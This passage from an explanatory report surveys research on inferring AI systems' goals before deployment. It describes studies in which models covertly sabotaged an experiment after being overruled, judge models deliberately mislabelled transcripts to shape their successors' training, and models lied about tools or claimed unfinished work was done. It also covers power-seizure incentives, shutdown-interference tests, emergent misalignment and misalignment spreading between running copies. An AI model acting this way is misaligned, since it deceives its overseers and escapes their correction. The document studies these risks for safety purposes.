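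However, many good strategies are general too. A commenter on *Physics of RL* notes that arithmetic probably carries over between environments without being a form of reward-seeking. The goal of doing what the user wants also applies to every task, and varied training should strengthen it as long as the rewards are accurate. Variety favours reward-seeking over that goal only where graders reward something users don't want.

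If the prediction is right, more varied training makes kludges less likely and general goals, good or bad, more likely. Many of the narrow goals that a developer can most safely ignore are kludges, so a developer whose training is very varied has less reason to assume that an odd behaviour is only a local habit. Neither the framework nor the toy model gives the probability that a particular system has become a reward-seeker.

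### Giving the system what it wants

A developer that cannot remove an unintended goal might satisfy it instead. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such goals to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they could eat no other way, but getting hungry doesn't stop them from being good people as long as they have food. Similarly, a system that wants high scores may be dangerous mainly when it has to deceive its developer to get them.

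Under the proposal, the developer offers the system a choice between a guaranteed benefit and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing the system wants most. The developer adjusts the benefit until the system is roughly indifferent between the two, then provides it on every similar task unless the system is caught undermining the developer's control. For a reward-seeker, the benefit might be a high reward that the developer applies to a copy of the network that is never deployed.

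Let the best inexpensive outcome be worth 1 to the system and being caught be worth 0. If the system believes with probability c that the developer will keep its promise, cooperating is worth 0.99c. Suppose an attempt to seize power would succeed with probability p, and success would be worth V. The system should make the attempt only if

p × V > 0.99 × c

For a goal that the developer can fully satisfy, V is 1, because power would add nothing to what the system could already get. With c at 90%, such a system would need an 89% chance of success for trying to seize power to be worthwhile. If seizing power were worth 100 times as much as the best inexpensive outcome, a 0.9% chance would be enough. The proposal therefore suits goals that can be fully satisfied, but does little about goals that more power would always advance.

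The main difficulty is finding out which kind of goal a system has. When Redwood Research's author explained the idea to Claude Opus 4.6 and tried the procedure twice, the model generally denied having such preferences. In one trial it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, and in the other it rejected both options. Two trials are weak evidence, and a system might deny a preference because it has none or because it expects disapproval.

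Satisfying a system's unintended goals could also make things worse. If 90% of its unintended motivation is for reward and 10% is for power, satisfying the desire for reward leaves the desire for power as its main unintended motivation, although the system would still have a reason to avoid losing the reward. A system with nothing left to gain might also stop trying on hard problems. A developer used to tolerating odd requests could mistake a sign of serious misalignment for another harmless preference.

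Redwood Research thinks the proposal is most promising for early systems that mostly aim to help and cannot yet take control, but whose goal of scoring well makes their safety research sloppy. People cannot easily check such research, and a guaranteed reward might lead the system to do it properly. This seems reasonable as an experiment, because developers can measure the effect on the system's work before relying on it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* makes a related proposal to shape training so that any reward hacking comes from a benign motivation to get reward instead of something more dangerous.

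### When a good cause leads to sabotage

Unlike reward-seeking, some unintended goals look like virtues. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated deployments in which such goals led models to deceive the people they worked for. The researchers deliberately searched for failures and refined their scenarios against particular models, so the rates below are not estimates for ordinary use or a fair ranking of developers.

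In one scenario, an AI research agent objected to an experiment because it would remove another model's ability to report on itself and withdraw consent, but the project leader overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once in 20 runs. The other ten models never did in their 200 runs, although they often intervened openly.

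Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its stated suspicion does not obviously explain the sabotage, though unstated suspicion might.

A more controlled experiment tested models that grade other models. Lynch and colleagues took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with political surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judge only had to label whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

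The researchers told the judge different things about how its label would be used. When told that a truthful label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When told that the wrong label would instead train future models against complying, it gave the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must account for most of the difference.

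A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label, which is an honest way to object. But when Lynch and colleagues kept the original definition and added an explicit option to decline, Claude judges still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of attempts. Models from other developers made far fewer errors under the original prompt, between 1.1% and 14.4% for the four whose rates the researchers highlight. However, the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to agree with, and other models might give wrong labels to support other causes.

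An AI system's wish to protect ethical refusals is harmless in most conversations, and many developers would welcome it. But when the system is a judge whose labels determine what the next model learns, the same wish corrupts the training data and gives the system unauthorised influence over its successors. The wish also fails the condition of narrow scope, though only because someone gave the system a role in which its labels affect many later decisions.

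Whether a goal is harmless depends partly on the goal itself. A habit of mentioning goblins would do little damage almost anywhere, while a desire for unlimited long-term power would be dangerous in any deployment that offered a route to it. For most goals in between, the deployment matters at least as much. It determines how long an episode lasts, whether the system can access its own reward, who checks its work, and whether it trains or monitors other systems. Goals may also change or spread between copies during use. A developer can therefore ignore a goal only for a stated use. For example, a developer might reasonably let a Claude model answer customers without review but have people check the labels it gives to training data.

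## Can behaviour in deployment be predicted without attributing goals?

The coding agent's goal matters to the company only because knowing it helps predict what the agent will do. If the company could forecast how often each kind of harm would occur, it could make a good deployment decision without inferring the agent's goal.

Failure counts from safety tests can be a poor guide to how a system behaves in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A developer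 who assumed that models always behave better in tests would have adjusted these results in the wrong direction.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI avoids invented scenarios by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
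2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have another model apply it to the replies. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from producing disallowed sexual content to saying a task was finished when it was not. They left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat.

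Replayed conversations also give a model few signs that it is in a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore have much less evidence that it was in one, though it might still notice that it did not write the earlier replies in the conversation.

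### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. Individual forecasts varied much more. These are four of the 20 for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
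|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools rose threefold, and the forecast predicted the rise. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

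Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods, one of which was OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes correctly, and the existing tests 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation predicted 20 of 27 correctly and the existing tests 16.

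The researchers also compared the simulation with a forecast that nothing would change. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results didn't support their main hypothesis that it would do better. They point out that it did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those cases, and a developer can't pick them out before release. The method seems to detect large changes well but mostly add noise when a behaviour stays the same.

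OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, but replaced them after release with forecasts from an improved simulation. It did so before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to find out where the errors came from. With a perfect simulation, the replayed rates would match the real ones. They often did not, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main cause was a difference, which it has since fixed, between the software that ran the simulation and the software that serves users. If that was the cause, later forecasts should be better.

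The search for unlisted misbehaviour has had only one real test case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their search would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common, and one success is weak evidence of how many others the search would miss.

### Agents that use tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because one task can involve hundreds of actions on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harms the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

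The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to GPT-5.4. They gave the model simulating the tools the record of the original task, the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some online services. GPT-5.4 then had to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of them.

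When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks in simulation, it misbehaved at close to its real rates. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. These results suggest that developers can extend the method to agents. However, it is easier for a model to simulate itself than to simulate a new model, and a stronger model might recognise a simulation that GPT-5.4 could not.

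### What replayed conversations leave out

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of turning up in a sample of a million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest oversampling conversations where failures are more likely and then correcting for the oversampling, but this requires knowing which conversations those are.

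People may also use a new model in new ways. Williams and colleagues roughly measured the effect using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The loss of accuracy is modest given the age of the conversations, but both collections consist of people chatting. Giving a model new tools may be a much larger change.

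The chat simulation regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to it or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. This result is reassuring for misbehaviour that fits into one reply, such as a false claim, but less reassuring for an agent that acquires permissions one at a time.

The graders are another weak point, because those that look for misaligned behaviour read the model's private reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its reasoning revealed misbehaviour less well. Tomek Korbak, who helped to develop the simulation method, said that monitorability "has no good substitute now", according to the news site Transformer. A forecast can look accurate after release even if the graders miss a kind of deception,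 because they will miss it in real conversations too.

### Changing one feature of the situation at a time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied what makes misbehaviour more or less likely, instead of how often it occurs. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, built 11 simulated workplaces that each gave a model a chance to do something its users would not approve of. In one, an assistant chose which messages a chief executive would see, and one message recommended discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of these situations. They called six of them strategic, because they affect what a goal-directed system would gain or lose by misbehaving:

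- whether the model has been given a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the people want
- whether the model faces replacement or restriction
- whether people will review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is supposedly private

The other six were instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the labels around the model's reasoning.

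The researchers chose the value of each feature at random and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They then fitted a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

odds of misbehaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

b sets the starting rate for a given model and workplace, and each c is the effect of one feature at its current value. Because the effects add inside the exponential, each feature multiplies the odds. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 49. If a goal conflict multiplies the odds by 1.5, the rate rises to about 3%. A second feature with the same effect would raise it to about 4.4%.

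Comparing rates in this way can distinguish between explanations that a single rate can't. If a model rarely interferes with its own shutdown, it may care little about survival, or it may just avoid interfering with anything people have set up. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest checking whether it interferes more when this would prevent the shutdown than when it wouldn't. A model that wants to survive should interfere more, while one with only a general tendency to interfere or not has no reason to change its behaviour.

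The strategic features explained about half of the variation that all 12 features explained, and between 30% and 70% of it for most models. This share depends on which features the researchers picked, so the results for individual features are more informative. Where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything made little difference, which is evidence against these models carefully weighing consequences. But the researchers described that feature more subtly than the conflicts, so the models may have missed it.

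More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, especially recent Claude models. Much of that effect came from a workplace scenario in which a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase. When there was a conflict, the Claude models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email. The study counted this as misbehaviour, though it could equally be caution.

None of these results can be used to estimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. The models hardly ever misbehaved in the first versions of the workplaces, so the researchers revised them until they saw enough misbehaviour to study. To avoid favouring one explanation, they tested each revision on random combinations of features. Some models also said they were in a test. A developer could still use the study to decide what to vary in its own tests.

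### Why goals might predict more

Both of these methods work best when the future resembles the situations already studied. A hypothesis about the system's goals can, in principle, also predict behaviour in situations unlike those. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Someone who describes the bear this way can predict how it might respond to a warmer climate, which they could not do from a record of past winters alone.

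UK AISI makes a similar point in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of its study. A model that deletes messages when it faces a conflict might be pursuing its own goal, or the conflict might have drawn its attention to the chance to delete them. The two explanations predict different behaviour in untested situations. UK AISI therefore wants researchers to build models of how AI systems make decisions, including their goals and beliefs.

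Bellot and colleagues worked out how far such predictions can go. They assume that an agent has a world model, meaning an internal picture of what causes what, and that observers can't see it. They call an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if observers can rule out at least one action, whichever world model the agent has. This may be all a developer needs, because a developer who can rule out the dangerous action doesn't have to know which safe action the agent will take.

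### A medical AI with two treatments

Their example is an AI that chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible. During training, 40 of every 100 patients have healthy blood pressure. Of these, 20 do well on A and all 40 do well on B. The AI has learned these figures correctly. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug that gives them all healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

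For the 40 patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, nothing changes. For the other 60, nobody has seen how either treatment works once their blood pressure is healthy, so the AI might believe anything:

| Patients | Do well on A | Do well on B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with healthy blood pressure already | 20 | 40 |
| 60 whose blood pressure the drug changes | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
| All 100 | 20 to 80 | 40 to 100 |

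If the AI believes that the other 60 patients would all do well on A and none would on B, it expects 80 successes from A and 40 from B. As a share of all patients, B's advantage is then 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. If it believes the reverse, A's advantage is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. An observer could rule out one treatment only if the other's lowest possible advantage were above zero. These are the lowest possible values, and both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment and the AI is not weakly predictable.

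In this example, the observer can rule out A only if B's observed lead is larger than the share of patients in an unfamiliar condition. The lead is 20 patients in 100 and the unfamiliar share is 60, so the observer can't rule out A. If 90 of every 100 patients already had healthy blood pressure, and the treatments worked as well for them as before, B's lead would be 45 and the unfamiliar share only 10, so the AI would certainly choose B.

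The calculation rests on strong assumptions:

- In the training environment, the AI's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct.
- It always takes the action that it expects to be best.
- Observers can see the quantity that it is trying to maximise.
- Observers know what has changed in the new environment.

Bellot and colleagues also relax several of these assumptions. If the AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong, the two lower bounds fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a good result, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the AI's goal relates to the measured one, both bounds fall to −1, and observing the AI's behaviour gives no information about what it will do. The same is true if the AI learns that something has changed but not what. Observing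 the AI in several environments can narrow the bounds.

Knowing an agent's goal is therefore not always enough to predict its behaviour. The observer in the first version of the example knows the AI's goal but can't tell which treatment it will choose. A developer worried about a hidden goal knows even less. But these are worst cases that give full weight to strange beliefs, such as the belief that a treatment which worked for every patient with healthy blood pressure will fail for all the new ones. A developer that considers such beliefs unlikely can still make a useful prediction, though, as with reward inference, its confidence comes from its own prior and not from the AI's behaviour.

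### Whether there is a goal to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure a system's goal objectively. They start from a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it pursues that goal. For example, a mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze seems to want it, unlike one that wanders at random.

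They raise several problems for this approach. In a maze without cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that does not. Even if the mouse reaches some cheese, it may have wanted that piece, any piece, or just something to eat. With two mice, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

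They argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem, because many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large language models, because a classifier that fails on the raw weights of small networks might succeed on a large model's internal activity as it runs.

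Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits a system rather than a property of the system. This is a serious objection to trying to discover an AI's one true goal. It matters less to a developer that uses goal hypotheses only to choose between options. There is no single answer to whether a mouse wants cheese in general or a particular piece, but a developer with a similar question about an AI needs an answer only if the two hypotheses call for different decisions.

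The maze without cheese is more troubling. The mouse has no chance to get cheese there, so its behaviour gives no evidence about whether it wants cheese. Test environments without a bank account have the same limitation.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goal measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, which also narrows the disagreement. They would rather observe systems in realistic simulations, but concede that people's use of AI keeps changing, so a simulation based on present use may not fit future use. OpenAI's method has the same problem.

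### Which approach suits which decision

Direct forecasts are most useful for frequent, mild failures. Suppose the coding agent's only fault is that it sometimes reports unfinished work as finished. Every 100 such reports per 100,000 tasks cause a loss of 1, and restricting the agent would prevent them but cause a loss of 5. The company should deploy the agent without restrictions if the rate is below 500 per 100,000. If the true rate could be 1.5 times the forecast, a forecast of 281 still supports deployment, but a forecast of 400 does not. The company can make this choice without knowing whether the agent is careless or wants to please its grader. It would need to know which if it planned to train the habit away, because the same remedy may not work for both.

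Clean replays provide less evidence about rare, severe failures. Suppose again that only the intended goal and power-seeking remain possible, with odds of 49 to 1 in favour of the intended goal. The company needs odds of 190 to 1 to deploy. If a power-seeking agent would do something disastrous in one task in 10 million, a million clean replays would improve the odds only to about 54 to 1. The company would need about 13.55 million clean replays to reach 190 to 1.

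A goal hypothesis can greatly shorten the search by suggesting where to look. Suppose one task in 10,000 gives the agent a real chance to gain access, and a power-seeking agent takes one such chance in 1,000. The overall rate is still one in 10 million tasks, but about 1,355 clean tests that each offer such a chance would be enough. This reduction depends on the hypothesis being right and on the agent not recognising the tests. If the agent would instead misbehave in a situation nobody thought of, these tests would not reveal it, although a broad set of replays might include that situation.

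Neither approach offers much assurance about uses unlike any in the past. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Conversations with earlier models would have been a poor guide, since those models had not worked for so long without help. Someone with a theory about the model's goals might have predicted that persistence would lead it to get around obstacles, but probably not how often.

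OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access, without having to determine the model's goals. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which people look for hidden problems. A developer can record the new use during a limited release and replay those records with the next model, but this approach is suitable only when the developer can notice and reverse any failures.

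## Does a judgment still hold after fine-tuning, a new version or new tools?

A company's decision to deploy an agent depends on what it believes the agent's goal is, which options it has, and the losses from each option. Each of these can go out of date separately. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, may change the goal. New tools may raise the losses while the goal stays the same, and a new safeguard may add an option. How much of the judgment the company must redo depends on which of these changed and on what it wrote down the first time.

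### What to write down

Suppose again that only the intended goal and power-seeking remain possible, with odds of 49 to 1 in favor of the intended goal, and that the company gives two agents the password test. Agent A leaves the password alone in one run, and agent B does so in two independent runs. Each clean run multiplies the odds by 9, so the probability of power-seeking falls to 0.23% for A and 0.025% for B. Both are below the 0.52% threshold, so the company deploys both agents.

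Later, one of two things happens. New tools might raise the loss from deploying a power-seeking agent from 1000 to 5000. Or a monitor might become available that means a loss of 1 for an agent with the intended goal and 60 for a power-seeking one. The expected losses are in brackets, with the best option first:

| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision | Deploy (2.3), restrict (5.1) | Deploy (0.3), restrict (5.0) |
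| New tools | Restrict (5.1), deploy (11.3) | Deploy (1.3), restrict (5.0) |
| New monitor | Deploy with it (1.1), without it (2.3) | Deploy without it (0.3), with it (1.0) |

The company has learned nothing new about either agent's goal, but its best choice for agent A has changed twice. If it had recorded only "safe to deploy", it would have the same record for both agents and would have to test them again to find out which one to restrict. With the probabilities on file, it only has to redo the arithmetic. In Blackwell's terms, the verdict is a garbling of the probabilities, so it is never more useful than they are and is sometimes less useful.

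Better still, the company can record how strongly each test counted against each goal. A reviewer who started with a 10% probability of power-seeking could then apply the same factor of 9 to agent A, get 1.2%, and restrict the agent. The record should also state which goals the company considered and which version, tools and instructions it tested, so that reviewers can tell when the evidence no longer applies.

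### Narrow training with broad effects

The belief about the goal is most obviously in doubt when someone changes the model's weights. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer requests for Python code with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

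Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. In the original tests, models trained on the same insecure code also did not change when the users in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request mattered because it gave a harmless reason for the flawed code.

The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original researchers had selected for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how broad the change was.

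Training on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. They also got it through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers. Training on reward hacking in real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. For the company with the coding agent, that increase could matter more than offensive opinions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes the general point that a single misalignment rate does not show what kind of misalignment a model has.

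It remains unclear why the effect is so broad. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations. The first is that the model treats bad examples as evidence about what kind of character it is supposed to be, and that character then affects everything it writes. The second is that the breadth is a side effect of changing weights that also happen to govern unrelated behaviour.

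Nadaf looked for such a character in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model's internal activity differed when the same text was attributed to a reckless speaker rather than a careful one, and the difference was similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern of activity during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

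This is good evidence for the first explanation, at least in one model. But blocking the pattern isn't yet a practical remedy, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, insecure code did not cause more misaligned answers than the version with a legitimate purpose, so the original contrast may not hold for every model.

### When the problem only appears to be gone

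Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds (the starting numbers that determine chance events in training). Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three did with only one.

The misalignment also tended to appear late. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill they were training. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples could remove it afterwards. Adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs seems less effective. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering a misaligned model towards honesty lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between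 20.8% and 24.2%.

A fine-tuned model can do well on standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt changes. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when instructed to write its answers as Python text, a model fine-tuned on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

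Further training on harmless examples worked better but did not remove the problem entirely. After 10,000 such examples, a model first trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the Python instruction, compared with 0% for a model that had never seen the insecure code. GPT-4.1 models trained on the version with a legitimate purpose had a similar weakness, giving misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class.

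Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early did not always protect against hostile prompts. Under such prompts, one large model whose training they had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version, although another did not. After a fine-tune, the company should repeat its old tests and add prompts that resemble the new training data, since those are most likely to reveal a change.

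### What similar training can support

A new version of a model often has much the same training as the last one. To see how much this helps, let s be the probability that the new version has the same goal as the old one. If it doesn't, the company falls back on its 2% prior:

q for the new version = s × q for the old version + (1 − s) × 2%

For q to be below the 0.52% threshold, s must be at least 83% for a successor to agent A and at least 75% for a successor to agent B. Even if the company were certain that the old version was not power-seeking, s would have to be at least 74%, so more evidence about the old version can't make up for doubt about whether the new one resembles it. One clean password test on the new version would lower the probability from 2% to 0.23% without relying on the old version's record.

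Some evidence suggests continuity between models. For example, the goblin habit of earlier OpenAI models carried over to GPT-5.5. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

The same training does not always produce the same result. Dubiński and colleagues trained several models on identical data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, changing only the random seed. They used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the strange behaviour expected. When they later told the models to be funny in role-play and asked their names, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. Because the researchers planted the problem deliberately, these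 results don't show that ordinary training is this erratic, but they do show that similar data doesn't guarantee similar behaviour.

If an audit misses a problem in one version, similar training is also a reason to expect the problem in the next. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as that in its models' cybersecurity incidents. It also found that biased reasoning, one of the problems behind the incidents, had decreased over successive production models, and it suspects that changes to its training environments were responsible. The decrease is encouraging, but if a change in training caused it, it isn't evidence that similar training makes a model safe.

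Anthropic's risk reports treat experience with earlier models as evidence, which is reasonable if the company can defend a high value of s. A more capable successor may also do more damage with the same goal, so the company has to revise the losses it assumes as well as its beliefs about the model's goals.

### New software around the same model

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

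B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold, and C is the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. They give the example of two medical systems that use the same model. One passes on a doctor's question about a drug interaction directly, while the other first makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. The two systems behave differently, and no test of the model alone could reveal that.

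Vishwarupe and colleagues then examined 16 existing benchmarks. None scored whether a model's answer helps the user check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. They also tested three models in four scaffolds, producing 180 transcripts. A scaffold that prompted the model to help users check its answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for this from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 in every scaffold.

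The basic argument is sound, since a result that depends on three things can't be worked out from one of them. But the experiment measures how helpful answers are to users and provides little evidence about goals. Claude may simply have followed an instruction that GPT-4o ignored. Vishwarupe and colleagues also accept that tests of the model alone are easier to repeat and compare, and they want developers to keep those tests and add tests of whole systems.

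In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran a much larger experiment that kept the models and questions the same and changed only the scaffold. Six models answered questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and when to refuse, both directly and in three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. Letting a model reason in steps with simple tools lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, as did having a second copy criticise the answer. Both effects were too small to matter by a standard Gringras had set in advance.

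The third scaffold split each question into parts for separate copies of the model and then combined their answers, which lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 7.3 points. The copies usually did not see the multiple-choice options, so they were in effect answering a different question. The effect also varied widely. On the flattery questions, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with this scaffold, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

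A company can't infer from these results that its own scaffold is harmless, even though two of the three scaffolds tested had almost no effect on average. Gringras did not test for scheming or use complete commercial agents, and built most of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. The results do show that a scaffold can change a safety score by changing what the model sees, even if the model's goal stays the same.

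A scaffold might also bring out a goal that the model already had. For example, a coding scaffold might contain an instruction like the Python one that exposed misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' models. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model trained to behave well in one scaffold may still misbehave in another. The company should therefore run its important tests in the scaffold it plans to deploy.

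### Change while the system is running

A system's goals may also change during use, even if nobody updates it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this is the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile to their developers in the near future. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A model with mostly good motives might adopt a harmful long-term goal in some rare situation, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task.
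2. Tests before release would probably miss this, because the situation is rare and may arise only in deployment.
3. A running copy with a long-term goal has a reason to pass it on, since more copies can do more work towards it.
4. It could do so through shared code, memory files or the internet. If it had broken into the developer's systems, it could also alter other copies' instructions or the servers that run them.

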